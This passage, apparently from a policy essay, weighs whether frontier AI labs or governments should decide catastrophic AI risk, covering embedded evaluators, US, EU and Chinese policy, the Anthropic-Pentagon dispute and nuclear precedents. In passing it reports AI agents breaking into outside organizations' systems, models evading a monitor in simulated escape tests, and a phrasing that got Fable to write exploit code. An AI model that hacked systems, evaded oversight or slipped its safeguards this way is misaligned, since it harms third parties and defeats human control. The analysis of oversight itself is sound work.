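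Replacing the labs as builders would be even harder. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) projected that a frontier training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of advanced chips, as much power as the largest nuclear plants produce, and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. The labs' staff might also refuse to work for the state, since a forced transfer could lead them to threaten to quit en masse, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023 to bring Altman back.

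### The gap in money, pay and access

Public bodies have far less money than the labs. Britain gave the forerunner of its AI Security Institute £100 million in 2023, a generous sum by the standards of other governments. For 2024, the US Congress allowed up to $10 million for the institute that became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they also handle matters well outside frontier safety. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the capacity to evaluate frontier AI. Anthropic's share alone would average at least $200 million a year, at least 20 times the American institute's 2024 allowance.

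In 2025, the British institute advertised technical jobs at up to £145,000, or about $190,000. Two years earlier, OpenAI had advertised jobs on its Superalignment team at $245,000 to $450,000 plus equity, which may matter more than the salary because early employees of a lab can become very rich. Governments can still recruit some people who care more about the work than the pay. Jade Leung, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, became the British institute's chief technology officer. In September 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would also advise the government's AI taskforce on security.

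A government could solve the pay problem with a sum that is modest by its own standards. Access is harder, because the British and American institutes have mostly tested unreleased models under voluntary agreements, which let the lab decide how much the institutes see. The EU can demand access by law, but its code of practice asks labs to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access without defining the term. Apollo Research (2026), a nonprofit-turned-company that tests models for deception, warned in May that without deeper access, governments and independent evaluators might soon struggle to verify labs' claims about loss of control.

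The labs have therefore created some of the expertise gap themselves. *AI companies aren’t really using external evaluators* reports that Google gave outside testers of its early Gemini models only versions with safety training, and didn't let them train the models further. Testers with such limited access learn what a model does with its safeguards in place, but may learn much less about what it could do for someone who had removed them. If a lab withholds the access outsiders need to judge its models, it can't fairly cite their ignorance as a reason to keep deciding alone.

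Public bodies can also come to depend on the companies they are supposed to check. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources for a new British biosecurity laboratory. That is a useful contribution, but staff who need the companies' resources may find it awkward to conclude that the companies' models help people make biological weapons.

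### What outsiders have found anyway

The British AI Security Institute compared the hacking abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of closed ones. It found that the best recent open models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, whereas the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap suggests how long holding back a model might keep similar abilities from becoming widely available. No lab is well placed to measure it impartially, because each has a commercial interest in how its own models compare.

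In May 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Any good social scientist might have noticed these faults without inside knowledge of how to train a model, which suggests that the relevant expertise is less concentrated in the labs than their defenders assume.

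Outsiders have also found technical weaknesses. A METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new ones.

METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic is improving its models shows both what outsiders can do and what stops them. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same report, where it called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two, but it was more reassuring than the company's own evidence.

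METR assessed Anthropic with only about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly half a year of one person's work. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data, but did not try the unreleased models itself. Its best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised METR.

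METR needed Anthropic's researchers to explain what many of the numbers meant, which gives the defense some support. But those researchers could not settle the question either, even with more data than METR had. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration came from AI, and METR wrote that both groups remained significantly uncertain about much of the redacted evidence.

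### Building, judging and deciding

The expertise argument conflates three jobs: the technical work of training, testing and securing a model; judging whether the evidence shows that the model is as safe as its developer claims; and deciding how much risk is acceptable, and for whom.

Suppose a lab's engineers estimate that releasing a model would create a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe and speed up medical research by a year. Making this estimate requires knowing the model well. The people who check it need to understand the methods and see the data, but they don't need to be able to build the model, just as an accountant can audit a bank without being able to run one. Whether a year of faster research is worth a 1 in 10,000 chance of mass death is a question about values and authority, and experience training neural networks doesn't help anyone answer it on behalf of people who never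 agreed to the risk.

Ball, who defends private governance, lists seven safety tasks for which he thinks only a developer could take primary responsibility. They include checking training data for security flaws, making models resist misuse, watching for illicit requests and giving models to the government for testing. He is probably right, but all seven involve doing safety work or giving other people information, not deciding how much catastrophic risk the public should bear. Ball also observes that because so few firms build frontier models, the government can keep track of them through the law without a massive near-term increase in state capacity.

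Only part of the work of auditing a lab requires scarce specialists. Gomez and colleagues divide audits into three kinds. Audits of the model itself, such as tests for dangerous abilities, need AI-safety specialists and go out of date quickly. Audits of the systems around it, such as access controls and incident response, can use ordinary computer-security skills. Audits of governance, such as who can halt a release and whether warnings reach that person, can use established methods with little specialist equipment.

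Audits of the last two kinds look for failures like the unused monitors and lost warnings behind the Hugging Face attack. An experienced safety inspector from an airline or a chemical plant might have asked who received such warnings and who had to act on them. The inspector could not have predicted what the agents would do, but OpenAI's experts did not predict it either.

People inside a lab also have a conflict of interest when they judge its work. Imagine a safety researcher who holds $5 million of the company's stock and believes that a model needs another year of testing. If announcing the delay would cut the share price by 40 percent, an honest recommendation would cost the researcher $2 million and make them less popular with colleagues who also own stock. Many people would still be honest. But Rosenbacke and colleagues sensibly want the person who challenges a decision to have pay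 and promotion prospects that don't depend on it going ahead. Insiders' technical knowledge makes their evidence valuable, but their conflict of interest is a reason not to let them make the final decision.

The expertise argument is strong against a plan to seize a lab and replace its staff, but much weaker against regulation, which would leave the experts in place and change who can overrule their employer.

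### Embedded evaluators since September

If evaluators can work inside a lab with an employee's access, as Amodei and Altman promised in September, expertise and authority no longer have to belong to the same people, and outsiders can watch a model from early in its development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier.

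More than 100 researchers and heads of organizations set out what such a program would need in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have the same relevant access as a lab's senior risk staff, speak privately with employees, report directly to the board and publish their evidence after limited, temporary redactions. They also wanted evaluators to have no other significant business with the lab and to be protected from lawsuits and loss of funding if they displease it.

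On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the six evaluators had company equipment and workspace. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR takes no payment for its work, although labs let it use their models for free.

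Accenture is a less convincing choice. It makes its money helping businesses adopt AI, and in December 2025 it formed a joint business group with Anthropic that planned to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use Claude. Because Accenture has so much to gain from Claude's success, it has a reason to avoid alarming Claude's customers. The arrangement also seems to conflict with the forum's condition about other business.

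OpenAI announced its own program on November 16 with METR, Apollo Research, the research nonprofit Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. The table compares three of the arrangements whose terms are fairly clear.

| | METR's research-speed assessment at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and length | About 2.5 full-time staff for eleven weeks | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December |
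| Access | Internal data and about 15 interviews; Anthropic could decline requests | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, including at least one used only inside OpenAI |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic could redact non-public information | OpenAI may ask for redactions; what employees say needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | OpenAI may ask for redactions; no results about internal-only models |

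In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, objects in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts them and isn't on a pre-approved list. This is a serious weakness, since a worried employee may not want management to know. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

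The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may be worse. If Transluce found a danger like the one in the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, it could not tell the public. But it will give the Safety and Security Committee its complete, unredacted findings, which makes the committee less dependent on OpenAI's employees for information and better able to use its veto.

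Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the program but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. METR's part is more ambitious. METR plans to search OpenAI's largest run of trial-and-error training so far for misbehavior that the company's own tests may have missed, and to set its own priorities within the agreed access.

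Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise than OpenAI has, but neither has given an evaluator the power to stop anything. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedding may achieve little if evaluators' findings have little influence on decisions. A lab can still let an evaluator see a danger, disagree about how serious it is and carry on.

### Auditors, verifiers and borrowed staff

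Internal audit is a cheaper way to get a second opinion. An internal audit team works for the company but reports directly to its board, and it normally has wider access than any outsider. Such a team might have told OpenAI's leaders about the agents' message board before July. Gomez and colleagues favor a mix, in which a permanent chief auditor brings in outside specialists as needed and gives them different levels of access to secrets. But the company still employs the chief auditor, and independence is hard to preserve when a founder dominates the company. At Meta or SpaceX, the auditor would report to directors whose seats depend on the founder's votes.

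Under Ball's proposal, licensed private verifiers would do the judging instead of the company. They could pay more than a government department, and several could try different methods at once. They might also pass safety information among labs, since labs that shared it directly could risk breaking antitrust law. But a lab might choose the most lenient verifier. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but a government that licenses verifiers would still need its own experts to recognize bad ones.

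Companies and nonprofits can supply some of these experts through secondment, which means lending staff to a public body. Secondment works best for explaining how a system behaves, because a lab employee who expects to return to the lab and still owns its stock is poorly placed to judge its products. Nonprofits can lend knowledge with fewer such ties, and METR already provides technical help to the EU's AI Office and works with the British institute. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which matter because even an evaluator the lab doesn't pay has a conflict of interest if they hope to work there next year.

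Governments could also build more of this expertise themselves. Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models in a joint project with companies, starting with a small pilot. Contractor-run nuclear laboratories are an older example of public ownership with private management. Either arrangement could keep specialists at work while giving governments the final decision, although a public project racing against competitors would have its own reasons to underestimate the risk.

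### When AI does the research

If AI can do much of an AI researcher's work, scarce expertise should become easier to get. METR's staff guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of Anthropic's recent acceleration, while stressing how uncertain this was. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, but now tried many more. A small public institute could use AI in the same way to write tests, search millions of records for misbehavior and check a lab's statistics, so it might need fewer highly paid specialists.

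But the best AI researchers of this kind are the labs' unreleased models. An institute that relied on open-weight models would be several months behind, and that gap matters more as progress speeds up. If the field moved twice as fast, four to seven months would contain as much progress as eight to fourteen months used to. An institute that relied on a lab's own model would be up to date but would need the lab's permission, and it would have to trust that the model gave honest help in investigating its maker. METR used its free access to Anthropic's models mostly to analyze data for its assessment of Anthropic. That was practical, but a public inspector should be able to get a comparable model from someone else.

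Computing power would remain scarce too. An institute gains little from a thousand automated researchers if it can't afford to run them or their experiments. Labs can pay for more researchers and experiments as they grow, so AI might widen the gap between labs and outside institutes even as it makes each hour of expertise cheaper.

Automation also weakens the labs' claim to special understanding. Their argument rests on what their employees have learned by doing the work, and the employees will learn less if models do more of it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If acceleration continues, insiders may increasingly have to judge work they did not do and have had little time to check, much as a public evaluator would, though they would still have better access.

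## Whether governments have been more careful than labs

Governments could buy or borrow much of the expertise they lack, but it would help only if they used it carefully. Labs and governments both say they take catastrophic risk seriously. A better test is what each did when caution would have meant giving up something it wanted, such as a lead over a rival, a weapon or the goodwill of an important industry.

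### Washington's changes of course

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that made companies tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and share the results of their safety tests. It relied on the Defense Production Act, the law Ackerman would use to take over the labs. The order gave officials information but no power to stop a release. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, hours after taking office.

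The White House wrote in *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI and will win it. But in June 2026, amid fears of AI-enabled hacking, Trump signed an order that brought back a milder kind of review. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, lets developers choose to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order expressly does not authorize compulsory licensing. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count based only on their hacking abilities, so a model that was unusually good at designing pathogens or deceiving its developers could fall outside the scheme.

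An earlier draft had asked for 90 days of review, 60 more than the final order. Trump called off a signing event in May, and Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead." One consultant told PPC Land that industry pushback, including objections from David Sacks, had caused the delay. Representative Don Beyer complained that companies could still release powerful models without meaningful review, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. The White House finished the testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

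This record looks a lot like the labs'. Biden's reporting rule lasted less than 15 months, while Anthropic's promise to pause lasted about 29 months. Anthropic withdrew its promise out of concern that careless rivals might get ahead, and Trump shortened the review out of the same concern about China.

On September 29, after months of news about AI agents breaking into other organizations' systems, Trump and the heads of the large AI companies announced a one-page accord. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that they agreed to hire independent auditors and to try to keep their AI from accessing other systems "in unintended ways". Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". *Trump's AI "constitution"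 crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) points out that The New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's agents began hacking outside systems.

The accord has since become a little firmer. On December 3, the administration's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four of the accord's goals, including hiring outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). But the accord is still nonbinding, so a company that misses a deadline breaks no law. The government's own testing center, which the White House has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, may also be losing some independence. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that one of the president's offices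 had asked the center's officials to report to it informally. That might speed up decisions, but it would also make it easier for politics to influence technical findings.

### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic and the Pentagon could not agree on how the military might use Claude under their $200 million contract of July 2025. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its models in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, or for mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to permit any lawful use.

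In February 2026, after Anthropic refused these terms, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its models. In early March, the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk". The label required the military to stop using Claude and prohibited defense contractors from using it in their government work (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two legal provisions, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The judge found that Anthropic's products were not a meaningful threat to national security and that the government had violated the company's right to free speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington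 upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work that the Pentagon considered necessary and within the contract (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

By late October, Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work. The two rulings are compatible because they concern different provisions, and neither decides who should set the limits on military AI.

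The government has a serious argument. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can refuse to fund a war, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives to decide which lawful missions the armed forces may carry out. A commander who relies on a model also has to know that its maker's rules won't cause it to refuse an order mid-operation. This argument should trouble critics who believe that private labs have no right to decide how much danger the public faces, since the government was making a similar claim about war.

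But refusing to take part in something is different from imposing it on other people. Anthropic's limits left the Pentagon free to end the contract and look for another supplier, while nobody can opt out of the risk when a lab releases a catastrophically dangerous model. The Pentagon went further than changing suppliers and restricted what other companies could use in their defense work, which is hard to justify as simply a customer's choice.

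"Any lawful use" is also a weaker limit than it sounds, because no US statute bans fully autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Pentagon can rewrite it. Until Congress passes a law, the military would largely set its own limits, much as the labs do with their safety frameworks.

Anthropic's refusal is good evidence that a lab will sometimes accept a loss on principle. The contract was worth about 0.6 percent of the company's revenue for the first nine months of 2026, but being barred from contractors' defense work and publicly labeled a security risk could cost much more. Anthropic has warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule. The other large labs have not taken a comparable stand, and Anthropic had joined them in dropping earlier bans on military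 work.

The principle at stake concerned how people use AI, which overlaps only partly with the danger that people lose control of it. An unreliable model controlling weapons could cause a catastrophe, and mass surveillance could help a government keep power, which is one of Ball's fears. But a lab that is strict about drones can still be careless about its own tests. While Anthropic was resisting the Pentagon in February, it had not yet noticed that one of its models had broken into another organization's systems the month before.

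### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

In June a different department, Commerce, forced two of Anthropic's models off the market. Anthropic had released Fable 5, for the general public, and the restricted Mythos 5 on June 9. Three days later the department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. AP's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) called the ban the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced AI.

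The government cited national security. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the department's letter gave no details, but that the company understood officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that researchers at Amazon had worded a request so that Fable found several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models could spot the same flaws, and that every other model it tested could write the same code. It trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also rejected harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

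Anthropic had an interest in minimizing the problem, but other researchers could check its claim about rival models. If the claim is right, the order didn't make any dangerous ability unavailable, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same things and stayed on sale. Excluding people by nationality was also a poor match for the stated danger, since an American criminal could use the same trick. Some observers therefore suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic again. Ball, who had served in that administration, told his followers that he couldn't tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme hawkishness, but that the order was "simply cartoonish". Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, wrote that "eventually a government takes you at your word" if you keep describing your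 product as a munition.

The order can also be seen more favorably. An official who hears that a powerful model's safeguards have failed, and can't yet tell how badly, has good reason to stop the model first and investigate afterward. Mowshowitz recommends that sequence for dangers that might be irreversible. Within hours, the order took offline a model that Anthropic says had hundreds of millions of users. Someone other than the developer then decided when it could return, an arrangement no lab has volunteered for.

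The process was much worse than the idea of letting the government block unsafe models. Only ten days earlier, the president had signed an order that disclaimed compulsory licensing, so no company could have known from government policy what would get its model withdrawn. Unexplained orders also give labs a reason to seek favor with officials rather than improve their safeguards. Anthropic said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

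### What Congress might change

Congress could create such a process, and by early December 2026 it had three major proposals before it. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The three bills otherwise differ considerably. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities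 grow, making it the only one of the three that directly addresses the AI race.

All three bills would give the government more power to block a model than OpenAI's or Anthropic's own proposals would. But none of them is law, and a politician risks little by sponsoring a bill until a vote is near. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028.

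### Europe and Britain

The European Union already has some of these powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their makers up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). For a lab with $40 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion.

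On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month over their agents' break-ins. By October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contained and tested their models. Some lawyers argue, however, that the AI Act's research exemption leaves the Commission without authority over such tests. If they are right, the EU can keep a dangerous product off the market but can do little about dangerous work inside a lab, where the Hugging Face attack began.

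The EU's written rules have been stricter than Washington's, but the EU has also had less to lose from caution, because its rules mainly restrain American companies. In 2023, when Mistral had a stake in the rules, three governments, including France's, tried to soften them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses by up to 16 months. European officials apparently feel competitive pressure too, although they kept the duties on makers of general-purpose models.

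Britain has chosen to study the danger rather than restrict it. Its AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before the June release. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning. When told to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent models evaded a monitor that could see only their actions more often than earlier ones did. This public work is valuable, and a lab preparing to sell shares might prefer not to emphasize such findings. But the institute can't order a lab to act on them.

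### China and the talks with Washington

Chinese labs such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are private and compete for customers much as American companies do, but the state can direct them when it chooses. Officials can influence them through licenses, investment and, in some cases, small shareholdings with special rights. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public in China have had to follow content rules. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithms. Companies have had to wait for approval before launching products, so the government is willing to accept commercial delay.

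Most of the Chinese government's caution about AI protects the Communist Party's control over information. A national standards committee's 2024 safety framework listed loss of human control among AI's dangers but set no binding limits on frontier models. The government has also let Chinese labs publish the weights of very capable models. Officials may ask more of the labs in private, but neither side publishes much about this, so outsiders can't tell whether the Chinese state is more careful about catastrophe than the companies it supervises.

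Talks between the United States and China could lead to limits on labs in both countries, whereas no lab has the power to bind its foreign rivals. Axios reported in September 2026 that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account said that AI should remain "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

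The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks included this. In 2024 Biden and Xi had publicly affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. A spoken agreement about all military decisions would go further, but either side could more easily deny it. The agreement also concerns how armies use AI, and neither government has announced a limit on how fast its labs may develop the technology.

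### Whether state laxity supports the labs

The claim that labs have been more safety-conscious than governments is true of some labs and one administration, but not of labs and governments in general. Anthropic was stricter than the Pentagon about military uses. Anthropic and OpenAI also held back models in 2026 that federal policy did not require anyone to review. But Europe imposed duties on labs, while Meta refused to sign the voluntary code for complying with them.

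The industry has also helped to make the American government lax. Companies reportedly raised objections before the review period was cut from 90 days to 30. The Straits Times also reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife together gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation doesn't prove that he bought any policy, but a company can't very convincingly argue that it should be trusted because government is weak if its leaders are financing politicians who favor weak rules. Anthropic can make this argument more credibly because it has publicly called for stronger rules, even though its own draft bill was weak.

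One administration's choices are also a poor guide to the state as an institution. American voters changed control of Congress in November, and a federal judge ruled against the Pentagon in August, while nobody outside SpaceX can vote Elon Musk out of control of it. But rapid reversal is a lasting weakness of American government, not only of its current leaders. Catastrophic risk may require steady precautions for decades, and one president can quickly cancel another's executive order, though a statute would be harder to undo.

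Government carelessness helps the labs' case more against nationalization than against regulation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab would stop 60 percent of the dangerous models it built and a careless government would stop 20 percent. Under nationalization, the government alone would decide, so the share stopped would fall to 20 percent. Under regulation, either could stop a model. If their judgments were independent, a dangerous model would get past both 32 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.8), so together they would stop 68 percent. Even a careless regulator would help, unless the lab relaxed its own checks because it expected the government to catch its mistakes.

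This result depends on giving the government the power to stop a model but not the power to make a lab build or release one. The Commerce Department used the power to stop a model in June, though clumsily. In the Pentagon dispute, the government punished a lab for refusing to allow certain uses, and it could put the same pressure on a lab that refused to build or release something it considered too dangerous. Leaving the labs in charge would not remove this threat, because they would still operate under the same government. A law protecting a developer's right to refuse would do more to preserve whatever caution the labs have.

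## Dangerous technologies under state and private control

Governments and companies have shared control of dangerous technologies in many ways since 1945, and nuclear energy has the longest record. In each case it matters who owned the technology, who operated it, who checked the operator and what went wrong.

### The case for taking atomic energy out of national hands

In January 1946 a US State Department committee led by Dean Acheson asked five consultants how the world could keep atomic energy from being used in war. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power company, chaired the group. The others were Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, and three executives from New Jersey Bell, Monsanto and General Electric. Their report is known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

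Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, unanimously rejected a plan in which nations would promise not to build bombs and international inspectors would check that they kept their word. Making reactor fuel and making bomb material involve mostly the same steps, so inspectors would have to judge a country's intentions at every mine and plant. They would also need to know as much as the people they were watching. A single enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, and talented scientists wouldn't want such dreary work. Above all, each country would suspect its rivals of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat too.

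The consultants proposed that an international authority own and run everything dangerous, including uranium mines, enrichment plants and weapons research. Countries and companies could do safer work under license. Inspectors would no longer have to guess at intentions, because any uranium mine outside the authority's control would be a warning. The plan relied on uranium being indispensable and on the authority regularly reviewing which activities were dangerous. The review was a wise precaution, because the consultants thought that people might never reproduce the sun's nuclear reactions on earth, but the United States tested a hydrogen bomb six years later.

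Critics of private AI labs can draw on this reasoning, but it counts just as much against a national takeover. The consultants wanted to bar "nations or their citizens" from the dangerous work because they thought rivalry between countries would defeat any safeguard. The United States took a version of their plan to the United Nations and settled for a national monopoly after the Soviet Union rejected it.

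The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created that monopoly. It made a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the owner of all fissionable material and of every plant that could produce enough of it for a bomb. The act promised "just compensation" to anyone who already owned such material, which Ackerman would deny the owners of AI companies. It is a strong American precedent for state ownership but a weak one for expropriation, because the government had paid for nearly the whole industry during the war and there was little private property to take.

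### Private operators in a state monopoly

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 let the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) hire companies to run its plants if they accepted frequent inspections and followed its safety rules. General Electric ran the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State, and the University of California ran Los Alamos. A subsidiary of AT&T ran the Sandia laboratory, which engineered the non-nuclear parts of bombs. The arrangement let the government keep both final authority and the specialists. Its weakness was that the AEC badly wanted the plutonium made by the contractors it inspected.

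DuPont ran Hanford for the Army during the war, and General Electric took over in 1946. To get plutonium quickly, workers processed uranium fuel before much of its radioactive iodine had decayed, and the iodine escaped through the smokestacks. Hanford released more than 700,000 curies of iodine-131 between 1944 and 1972, most of it in the first few years. In December 1949, staff deliberately released about 8,000 curies in an experiment meant to help the Air Force detect Soviet plutonium plants. Nobody warned the people living downwind, who found out in 1986 when the Energy Department released thousands of pages of old documents under pressure from citizens and journalists.

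A later federal study of 3,440 people exposed as children found no more thyroid disease among those with higher estimated doses, so the releases may have done less medical harm than their size suggests. But the government had decided to take that risk for the residents without telling them, and critics accuse AI companies of doing the same.

Contractors still run many of these sites, and taxpayers carry the liability. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that the Energy Department may cover its contractors' entire liability for a nuclear accident, which the law limits to $16.6 billion. The department can fine contractors for breaking safety rules, and their employees can face criminal charges for deliberate violations. A government that took over an AI lab and hired the old staff to run it would have to decide whether to give them similar protection. They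 might refuse the work without that protection, but it would also give them less financial reason to be careful.

### Failures that governments kept secret

On January 24, 1961, a US Air Force bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke apart near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Each bomb had a yield of nearly 4 megatons, about 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. As one fell, its parachute opened and it went through most of the steps that lead to detonation. Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia, wrote in 1969 that three of the bomb's four safety mechanisms had failed, and that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

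The switch held, but engineers still disagree about how close the bomb came to exploding. The public knew about the crash at the time, but Jones, a competent critic inside the government, had written a memo about the danger that stayed secret for 44 years, until 2013.

The Soviet biological weapons program was worse. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, then secretly expanded its program, partly through an organization that posed as a civilian drug maker. The treaty had no inspection system, so it depended on the kind of good-faith pledges that Barnard and colleagues had considered worthless among rivals. On April 2, 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but in 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had been responsible.

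Each of these governments set its own safety rules and decided what outsiders could learn, as an AI lab does today, but the government's secrets lasted far longer. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, while the people near Hanford waited more than 36 years to learn of the 1949 experiment. A government can classify an accident and prosecute employees who reveal it, whereas a company has weaker means of hiding one.

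### When the promoter was also the regulator

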